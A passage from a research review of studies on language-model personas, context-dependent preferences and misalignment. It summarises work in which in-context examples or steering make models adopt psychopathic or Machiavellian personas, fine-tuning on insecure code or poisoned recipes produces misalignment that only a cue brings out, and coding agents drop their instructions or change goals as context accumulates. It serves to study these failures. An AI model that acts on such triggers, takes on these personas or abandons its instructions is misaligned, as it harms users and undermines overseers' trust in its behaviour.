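| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

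All the figures are correlations. The Big Five questions predicted almost nothing in either version.

The sycophancy row supports the sceptics. Models appeared to report their own sycophancy accurately, but only while their answers to the questionnaire were still in the input. Their behaviour changed when those answers were removed, so the questionnaire had influenced what it was supposed to predict. The implicit-bias row is much harder for the sceptics to explain. The models' stereotyped associations were almost identical in the two versions, so there was something stable to measure. However, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped associations, the opposite of what the self-reports would suggest.

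Honesty is an intermediate case. Most of the correlation between self-report and behaviour survived when the two were measured in separate conversations, but the task measured how well a model's confidence is calibrated, which is different from whether it lies. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive link across separate conversations.

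Advising users is closer to what assistants usually do. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, rewrote questionnaire items as recommendations and built 2,262 everyday dilemmas from them, each with two possible actions. Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the recommendations and gave users free-text advice on the dilemmas. The researchers compared the ratings with the advice using only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because an obviously right answer could hide a model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

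How often a model picks the impulsive action depends on how reckless that action is, so the midpoint of that measure need not match the midpoint of the self-rating scale. This makes the comparison weaker evidence against the self-ratings. But the self-ratings also often ranked the models in the wrong order, and moving the midpoint would not change the order.

Results from the same experiment count against the sceptics. When Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 20 answers to a dilemma, a model gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average, even where people split evenly. The models wrote freely, so a tendency to pick high numbers or the letter B can't explain this. Different models also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. The share of bias that Meyer and colleagues calculated covers only differences between models, so a tendency common to all models would not lower it.

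Preferences measured with forced choices can also differ from behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from direct questions and used them to predict the final round of several games, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would win for itself. Errors for the other player's winnings and for the environment varied by game and model.

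The sceptical position therefore makes a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim, that a score from one format need not predict behaviour in another, has good support. The stronger claim is that the scores reflect nothing in the model. It implies that once researchers fix the format and balance the order of the options, the remaining variation should be noise.

### Changing the task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests the stronger claim. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues kept the pairwise format but varied the deployment context. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary), and also without a writing task. For each writing task, the prompt named the task before the options and followed them with an instruction to carry out the task and pick a winner. The models were two Llama models with 8 and 70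 billion parameters, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which together made more than 1.2 million choices.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of opinion, such as which country has better "vibes", and two, about democracy and life expectancy, had a factual basis. Each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in both orders. For each model, question and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the contexts led to different choices. They counted only choices that stayed the same when the options were swapped, which ruled out a fixed preference for one position. Of the 300 tests, 111 (37%) showed a significant difference, compared with about 15 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

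They then ran two controls on the larger Llama model, where context had significantly changed choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the prompts without changing the task significantly changed choices in 3 of 30 comparisons, and varying the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about the number expected by chance. Any change to a prompt may alter some answers, so if rewording had shifted choices as much as a new task did, there would be no reason to think the task itself mattered.

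The shifts also had a direction. The next table gives the average number of places by which the larger Llama model ranked Global North countries above Global South countries on the four opinion questions.

| Context | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

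Random error would not put the vlog script last by a wide margin in both columns, and this context also favoured the North least at every temperature. All five models leaned further towards the South in the vlog script than on average, and further towards the North when they had no task. Five models would all lean the same way in a given context by chance about one time in 16, so this agreement is only suggestive, and the repetition under new wording is better evidence.

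Written reasoning didn't create the effect either. The models could normally write up to 768 tokens before choosing. When the larger Llama model had to answer immediately, context made a significant difference in 41 of 60 comparisons, up from 22 when it could write first.

Context changed choices in 37% of comparisons overall, but some of those changes probably have little to do with values. Choices changed in 31% of the comparisons on the two factual questions, including which country has the higher life expectancy, against 40% on the questions of opinion.

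### Exchange rates between outcomes

The second experiment used 50 outcomes based on those of Mazeika and colleagues, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and new powers for AI systems. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The broad ordering was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom in all of them. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and those involving animals and human lives shifted most. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked averting one death below preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

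An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set at zero. If averting a death has a utility of 2 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1, averting the death counts for twice as much as the money. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the highest rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median ratio averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. For the rate between money and human life, the median ratio was 1.89.

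These figures need more caution than the choices between countries. Random error would make the highest of five measurements exceed the lowest even if the context made no difference. Errors of about 10% in each rate would typically produce a factor of about 1.26, and a factor of 2.47 would take errors of about 40%. Errors that large seem unlikely for most outcomes, because each utility drew on 980 choices per context, but ratios become very unstable when a utility is close to zero. The researchers ran no rewording or temperature control for this experiment. When the Qwen model answered without reasoning, its median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36, which errors of 13% could produce. The evidence for changes in rank is stronger, since 18.8% of Qwen's comparisons between contexts were still significant without reasoning.

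### A mixture, or one policy that reads the task

The context experiments are strong evidence that these choices are not only answering habits, but they don't show what causes the choices. On the competing-strategies view, pretraining on newspapers, forums and video transcripts taught the model different ways of judging, and the task changes how much weight each one gets. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards this explanation.

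A single policy that takes the task into account would also fit the results. A travel writer might praise Nigeria's music in a video script and Switzerland's railways in a school essay without any change of values. Claude shifted most in both experiments and the smaller Llama least, as one would expect if more capable models were better at working out what a task calls for, but five models are too few to establish a trend. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. In the vlog script, the model also has to speak as the user who will read it out, so that task's distinctive results may come from a change of persona.

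The published choices would allow a sharper test. Suppose there are just two strategies, whose weights depend on the context and not on the countries. If p is the probability of choosing one country over another and w is the weight of the first strategy, then

(p_Reddit − p_neutral) / (p_vlog − p_neutral) = (w_Reddit − w_neutral) / (w_vlog − w_neutral)

The right-hand side doesn't mention the countries, so the left-hand side must be the same for all 105 pairs. Suppose a model prefers Peru to Canada 20% of the time with no task, 60% in a vlog script and 30% in a Reddit post. The Reddit post has moved the preference a quarter of the way from its no-task value to its vlog value. If the model prefers Japan to France 90% of the time with no task and 50% in a vlog script, it must prefer Japan 80% of the time in a Reddit post. A single policy that adapts to each task could move the two pairs by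 unrelated amounts. But a mixture of five strategies could fit any result from only five contexts, so the test needs either very few strategies or more contexts.

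## Does the balance shift predictably with more context?

A mixture model rules out very little if its weights can take any value in each context. Bigelow and colleagues propose a rule in which a persona's weight depends on how many examples of it the input contains and on how strongly an experimenter steers the model towards it. If the rule holds, developers could forecast how much context it takes to bring out a character that a model normally suppresses.

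### A formula for a persona's weight

The rule gives a persona's log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the persona's weight. Bigelow and colleagues propose that

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

and the log odds convert back into a probability by

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

N is the number of examples in the input, and m is the steering strength, which is negative when the experimenter steers away from the persona. The constant b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, so a persona that the model rarely adopts has a very negative b. The constant a sets how much each unit of steering adds to the log odds, and γ scales the effect of the examples. The constant α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks.

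The terms add up because Bayes' rule multiplies starting odds by evidence, and multiplication becomes addition on a log scale. If every example showed an answer that the persona would give and the model's default character would not, and each example counted in full, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier experiments with very long prompts found that models gain less from each further example, so the formula raises N to a power below one, as Wurgaft and colleagues do with training steps. Steering adds a constant because it moves the activations by the same amount whatever the input contains.

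For a made-up example, let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds without steering are then √N − 6.

| Examples in the input | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with a·m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The first 16 examples hardly change the model's behaviour, but after 20 more it has an even chance of adopting the persona. A tester who stopped at 16 could easily conclude that the model resists the persona, even though evidence for the persona accumulates from the first example.

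The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which the persona and the default are equally likely. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = ( −(a·m + b) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

In the invented case, the crossover is at 6 squared, or 36 examples, and steering with a·m = 2 reduces it to 4 squared, or 16. If further training made the persona less likely and lowered b to −12, the crossover would rise to 144. Suppressing a persona therefore raises the number of examples needed more than proportionally, but if γ is above zero, some number of examples is always enough.

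### How well the formula predicts

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five personas that post-training normally suppresses: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, and two nihilistic ones. Each example in a prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement, then gave the persona's answer, "Yes" or "No". The answer was "No" for half of the statements, so a model could not match the persona just by always answering "Yes". The researchers ran the main experiments on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and repeated them on a Qwen model with 7 billion and a Gemma model with 9 billion.

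They measured the probability of the persona's answer to a new question at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 29 steering strengths, averaging each combination over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted the formula's four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each persona and model. They then left out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the missing values. In Llama, predicted and measured values correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and observed crossover points at 0.97. The correlation for crossover points was also 0.97 in Gemma, but 0.91 in Qwen.

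The test was easier than these figures suggest. The researchers held out only steering strengths, most of which lay between strengths they had used for fitting, and every fit included all the prompt lengths. The correlations therefore don't show whether behaviour at up to 32 examples predicts behaviour at 128, which is what a developer would most like to know. Many of the averages are also close to 1 because the models adopted these personas after fairly few examples, and any curve that rises and then flattens would predict those values well.

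The formula also works only within limits. When the steering was too strong, the models' answers went back towards 50–50, even after 128 examples, and steering had no clear effect on the small model Phi-4-mini. For traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation was again 0.98, but that model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, so the larger model was easier to shift in this experiment.

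### One trait with a rising level

The formula fits the one-trait position equally well. In that position, the probability of a behaviour depends on the level of a trait minus the pressure against showing it. Suppose psychopathy is a single quantity that rises a little with each example and also rises with steering. If its level is a·m + γ·N^(1−α) and the pressure is −b, the curve is identical to the one above, with the same crossover points. Because the two accounts make the same predictions, even a very high correlation with the data is not evidence for one over the other.

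Statisticians know this as a choice between two kinds of model. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) assumes that each user belongs to one of a limited set of personas, and notes that this makes its model a finite mixture, related to latent class analysis. Item response theory, the source of the one-trait formula, instead places each person on a continuous scale. Telling which kind of model describes a group of people requires several answers from each person. The same is true of language models, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages that combine different questions.

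One could start by plotting a separate curve for each question. If the model mixes two personas with one weight, every answer moves from the default persona's probability to the target persona's as the weight rises from 0 to 1, so all questions reach their halfway points at the same prompt length. If a single trait is rising instead, mild statements should change first and extreme ones last. In the table below, the mixture uses the constants from the invented case. The one-trait model uses the same rising level, with a pressure of 4 against the mild statement and 8 against the extreme one.

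| Examples | Mixture, either statement | One trait, mild statement | One trait, extreme statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Averaged over the two statements, the one-trait model gives 0.26, 0.50 and 0.74. This curve is flatter than the mixture's, but a smaller γ would produce much the same shape, so the difference disappears once researchers average over questions and fit the constants.

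*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of what such curves might look like in larger models. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, OpenAI's GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The researchers also measured what the models did, for example by having them choose a tool whose use implied a position. When another model tried to persuade them over two to ten rounds, their stated positions mostly changed early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

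A mixture with a single weight can't easily explain this result, because statements and actions would then have completed the same fraction of their change at each context length. A single trait can explain it if acting on a view requires more of that trait than stating the view does. A mixture can also explain it if stating and acting draw on separate strategies, so the result is evidence against only the simplest mixture.

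### Do answers switch together?

Another test is whether answers within one conversation are correlated, as they are when a model holds one strategy throughout. In the hypothetical case, after 36 examples, two further answers would always match if the model had settled on one character, but would match only half the time if it had a trait at a fixed level.

The log-odds formula implies something close to the fixed trait. The model's first answer becomes the 37th example in the input. An in-character answer raises the probability of another from 0.50 to 0.52, while an out-of-character answer cancels one of the earlier examples and lowers the probability to 0.44. An ideal reasoner who believed that the persona always answers in character would treat a single contrary answer as conclusive evidence against that persona. In the formula, each answer has far less effect than this, which is hard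 to reconcile with one definite character speaking. If experimenters found that answers do switch together, the way the formula discounts evidence would need revising, even though the formula fits the averages.

A model's earlier answer can also affect its next one for reasons unrelated to personas. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the previous turn of 22 open models, then asked a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. In 21 of the models, changing the first answer shifted the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The shift in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 17 points, about twice the 8-point gap that the formula implies in the invented case.

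The second answer often moved in the opposite direction from the first, and in that Llama model it moved in the same direction for only 19% of question pairs. In one Qwen model, the share was 12% when the system prompt asked it to answer a survey as a member of the public, but 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. An experimenter who saw answers change together could therefore mistake this effect for a change of character.

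The statements Bigelow and colleagues used partly solve this problem. Half of them call for "No" from the persona, so if the persona has taken over, an in-character "No" should be more likely after an in-character "Yes". Averaging over all four combinations of "Yes" and "No" would cancel a simple tendency to repeat or reverse the previous word. Armstrong also found that removing one direction from the activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. Researchers could remove that direction and check whether in-character answers still tend to occur together, although in a few models the removal also changed many answers to questions asked on their own.

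### Looking for the weights inside the model

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for such weights in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same persona data. They gave it up to 128 statements by one of three personas, followed by a cue for another statement about itself. They described the model's state at the cue as a weighted sum of the three personas' average activations, which they had computed beforehand, with weights adding up to one. As the number of statements increased from 0 to 128, the weight of the persona in the input rose from one third to 0.95, and the weights of the other two fell to near zero.

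The activations moved towards a different point for each persona, as expected if the model were choosing between them. But the analysis forces the weights to add up to one, so even if the model represented three independent traits and the input raised only one, the other two weights would appear to fall. Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational. In small transformers trained on dice rolls and Markov chains, when they set the weights by hand, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture. Repeating this with personas in the Llama model would show whether it uses the weights.

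In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put narrow bad examples in the input of models from four families, without any fine-tuning. The models then gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions, and larger models were typically more susceptible. If each example raised only the trait it demonstrates, the effects should not be this broad, so the result supports a shift between characters. However, telling the models to prioritize safety reduced the misalignment, and telling them to prioritize the context increased it. Afonin and colleagues therefore explain the misalignment as a conflict between safety and following the context, which are strategies rather than characters.

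Context doesn't always have the broad effects that fine-tuning does. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* applied the belief account to facts in the input that together point to a historical figure. But three of the datasets that had produced broad changes in fine-tuning, including the one with archaic bird names, didn't produce them in context.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

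In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary conversations, and not just prompts containing a hundred answers in the voice of a psychopath, move a model away from its default persona. They used three open models: Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and also as the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the model's average activation in these roles to its average activation as the Assistant. A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model resembles its default persona while writing it.

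A more advanced model then played the user in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, regardless of which of the three more advanced models played the user.

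It is less clear that the drift builds up. Lu and colleagues tried to predict a reply's position on the axis from the meaning of the user's latest message alone. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. If each message pushed the model a little further, the content of a message should predict the push. Much of what looks like gradual drift may therefore come from users' messages becoming more emotional or probing. The log-odds formula, by contrast, gives the first example in the input as much weight as the last.

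The earlier conversation may still matter, because a user's tenth message responds to the messages before it and so carries information about them. Sending the same message after a short conversation and after a long one could settle this.

Distance from the Assistant also partly predicted harmful answers. In another experiment with the same models, a first message assigned a role and asked a harmless question, and a second made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model went along with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies at the Assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers. But angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, and demons gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default persona but not which persona has replaced it, so a single quantity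 can't account for the harm, and the result favours selection among characters.

The models were also not the most advanced of their time, none of them wrote out reasoning before answering, and other models played the users.

### Long sessions and newer models

More context can also return a model to its default behaviour. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) assigned characters to models and found that they returned to their usual behaviour over about 100 rounds of dialogue. A mixture account can explain both kinds of drift if the weights depend on what the added text contains, since a hundred ordinary questions and answers resemble the Assistant's dialogue more than a film character's. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a simpler explanation, in which the model attends less to its original instructions as more text follows them. On this account, length should matter whatever the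 text is about.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for length. They collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with AI coding agents, and copied each session's history at several points. At each point they asked the model a side question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and asked again after replacing the history with meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. After filler, the model typically answered that it had no preferences, whereas after a real session it might simply choose Python.

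In the most detailed comparison, 23 models read the history of one session, which covered 9,643 agent steps. For 17 of them, the real history changed the average score by at least 0.30 points compared with filler, so length alone can't explain the change. Across all 57 sessions, the change was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. It persisted when the software replaced old history with a summary. Histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be agentic work in general rather than the events of a particular session.

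The size of the change is much less certain. When Ding and colleagues had five models judge the answers, the average change was positive for some judges and negative for others, though the judges agreed on which of the tested models changed more. Simple counts of phrases such as "I don't have" and "my favorite" also showed the shift in the most closely studied session. Newer models are not consistently more stable. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 changed the most of any model tested (1.20 points), GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

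Under the log-odds formula, each further example moves the new persona's weight closer to 1, so a change that comes early and then levels off fits the formula only if it levels off near complete adoption of the persona. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' departures from users' instructions settled well short of that, at a limited level, and that reminders of the goal lowered that level. To produce such a result, the formula would need old evidence to fade or some of the new evidence to count against the new persona.

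Agents that pursue a goal over many steps provide the clearest evidence of switching. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps to maximize profit, then rewrote the system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal and let the same models continue for 10 more steps. The models almost always pursued one goal or the other perfectly, and hybrids were "exceedingly rare". An agent that holds one strategy at a time would behave this way, but a graded preference could produce the same choices once it passed a threshold, because the best way to pursue either goal is to put all the money into one kind of stock. The differences were also mainly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept the old goal, while the GPT models reliably adopted the new one.

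In another experiment, the agents' goal stayed the same, but messages in the simulation pressed them to abandon it. All the models except the older GPT-4o mini held to the goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued to drift in the same direction, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. Examples of drift in the input influenced these models more than arguments for it, which is consistent with Bigelow and colleagues' emphasis on examples as evidence.

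How far an agent drifts also depends on the value involved. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents broke their instructions more often as context accumulated, especially under pressure. They readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those two values. In the formula, each value has its own b and γ, so the crossover point measured for one value would poorly predict the crossover point for another.

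## Does the balance depend on training data and training stage?

In the log-odds formula, training determines the constant b, which sets how likely a persona is before the input contains any example of it. A developer can therefore try to shift the balance between strategies by changing the training data or the stage at which the model sees it. Both changes have large effects in experiments, but many of the results also fit a rival explanation, that training produces a single policy that has learned to behave differently under different conditions.

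### Misalignment that needs a cue

Researchers studying emergent misalignment usually fine-tune a model only on bad examples, but a developer's data would more likely contain a few bad examples among many good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat answers. They then asked the models the standard eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, so the good data seemed to have prevented misalignment.

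The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Nothing in the prompt concerned harm or security. With this prompt, models trained on data containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The answers contained the same harmful advice and extreme opinions seen in ordinary emergent misalignment, on subjects unrelated to code. Misalignment that appears only when the input resembles the bad training data is called conditional misalignment.

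Raising the share of bad data from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt only from 22.3% to 25.0%, so most of the effect was already present at 20%. GPT-4.1's rate, however, rose to 43.3%.

Code and chat look very different, which might make it unusually easy for a model to keep them apart. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a dataset of recipes that shared the same form, in which only the fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". Questions about being bored on a fishing trip drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while questions about being bored on a road trip drew none. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly, and gave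 some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

On some questions, more bad data lowered the rate of misaligned answers. For example, one question offers to grant the model a single wish, whatever the cost. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to this question peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check that this was not noise. The confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap.

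This is hard to explain with the simplest mixture account. If the model had one good strategy and one bad one, and more insecure code gave the bad one more weight, the rate could only rise. For it to fall, either the weight must depend on the question or the bad strategy must change with the data. A more mundane possibility is that models trained on a lot of code answer the question with code, which a judge may not count as misaligned. The average rate over all eight questions rose steadily, so it doesn't show the fall on this question.

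### Habits from separate datasets

Few developers would knowingly train on poisonous recipes, but similar cues can arise by accident. Post-training data come from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one thing. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn whatever else sets those datasets apart, such as formatting or vocabulary.

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the addition. Murray and colleagues tried a similar question in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. Haiku answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Neither honesty nor willingness to disagree seems to explain this difference.

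Anthropic's training data are not public, so Murray and colleagues looked for the causes of such habits in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer released all its training data. One of its datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when a person invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

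The researchers then trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Mistaken denials became rarer when they removed questions about false inventions or added questions about real ones with correct answers. In every case the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing the rest of the pushback dataset also reduced mistaken denials. So the habit came from both the specific question format and a more general readiness to contradict users that the models learned from other examples.

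The rate of a more trivial habit can closely follow the training data. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 training examples. Murray and colleagues varied the numbers of these problems with and without the phrase, and the trained models' use of it changed accordingly. They conclude that the model learns a probability of using the phrase. A mixture would produce this result, but so would a single policy that imitates frequencies.

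### When good data teach bad behaviour

In the experiments so far, either the training data contained bad answers or the model carried over a response to a nearly identical question. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models only on answers that were appropriate in their context. One dataset covered selection by sex, which is normal in livestock breeding but discriminatory when choosing employees. Another covered keeping research data, which helps others reproduce a study, whereas keeping an app user's private data may violate that person's privacy. A third described dangerous acts factually, such as animals jumping from cliffs.

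They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples from one of these datasets at a time. Training on animal breeding raised the share of misaligned answers about gender equality among humans from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for one of the four, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

| Questions about | Before training | After animal breeding | After research data | After dangerous acts |
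|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6 | 29.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 17.0 |
| Standard emergent misalignment questions | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Each dataset mainly affected its own subject, and almost no effect showed up on the standard questions. A general shift towards a malicious character would have raised the values in every row and shown up on the standard questions too.

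Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 safe answers from a standard safety dataset to the 1,000 examples about research data, and misalignment on privacy stayed high. But about 50 good answers to privacy questions brought it back to roughly its original level.

The rates are high partly because the researchers wrote each test question to resemble a training question, with a similar structure and often the same words. When they reworded the privacy questions, misalignment fell but remained well above its original level. They also found the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset, after selecting 391 examples in which the answer picks the best or worst of several options. In one, the question is which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these examples became more willing to name a group of job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random examples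 from Dolly.

The models' activations suggest why this happens. Before fine-tuning, the training questions and their matching test questions already had very similar activations, so fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. To test whether this similarity was a cause, Bakman and colleagues subtracted the test questions' average activation from each training question's activation during fine-tuning, which made the two sets less alike inside the network. In most cases this greatly reduced misalignment, although the models still learned most of what the training data taught.

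### What later training removes

A developer who discovers bad training data may try to correct the model by training it on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a model that was not trained on the insecure code.

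The researchers present the remaining 0.41% as a warning, since a model could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a user asks for code. But it amounts to only about ten of 2,400 answers, with 100 sampled for each of eight questions from each of three models. A model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code had given misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same prompt. The later chat data contained no such prompt, yet training on it removed nearly all the misalignment that the prompt brings out.

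Good data were therefore much more effective after the bad data than alongside them. This is probably because training on a mixture keeps rewarding the model for distinguishing the two kinds of input, writing insecure code in the code examples and being helpful in the chat examples. The second stage of the sequential experiment no longer rewards insecure code.

Later training doesn't always generalise so well. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and others, who let models learn to cheat in reinforcement learning and then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model worked as an agent. The two experiments differ in the model, the original bad behaviour and the training method, so it is unclear why the later training generalised in one and not in the other.

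Changing how the training data present the bad behaviour also leaves some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the security-course version of Betley's data, then placed the test questions inside a similar classroom request, even adding that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%. It stayed near zero in models trained on secure code, so the classroom wording alone did not cause the increase. In GPT-4o, however, the rate reached only 0.3%.

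Habits that arise by accident can also survive later stages. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each of three post-training stages: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Murray and colleagues found that the later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, in no pattern they could predict, but generally didn't eliminate them. For instance, mathematical typesetting in a question made the model more likely to write as if it were running software it couldn't use. This habit lowered its accuracy and persisted even through reinforcement learning on mathematics.

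### Which stage of post-training sets a value

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to reproduce example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through this stage and the preference training after it. At many checkpoints, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

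Models took on the stances of their example answers early in fine-tuning. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with a chatbot that tended to be neutral. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions whose answers are mostly supportive, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach a view on immigration.

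Preference training with two popular datasets changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which slightly understates it, because one of the three algorithms they compared raised the probability of supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the better and worse answers in a pair usually differed in style and rarely in the values they expressed, so training did little to favor one stance over another.

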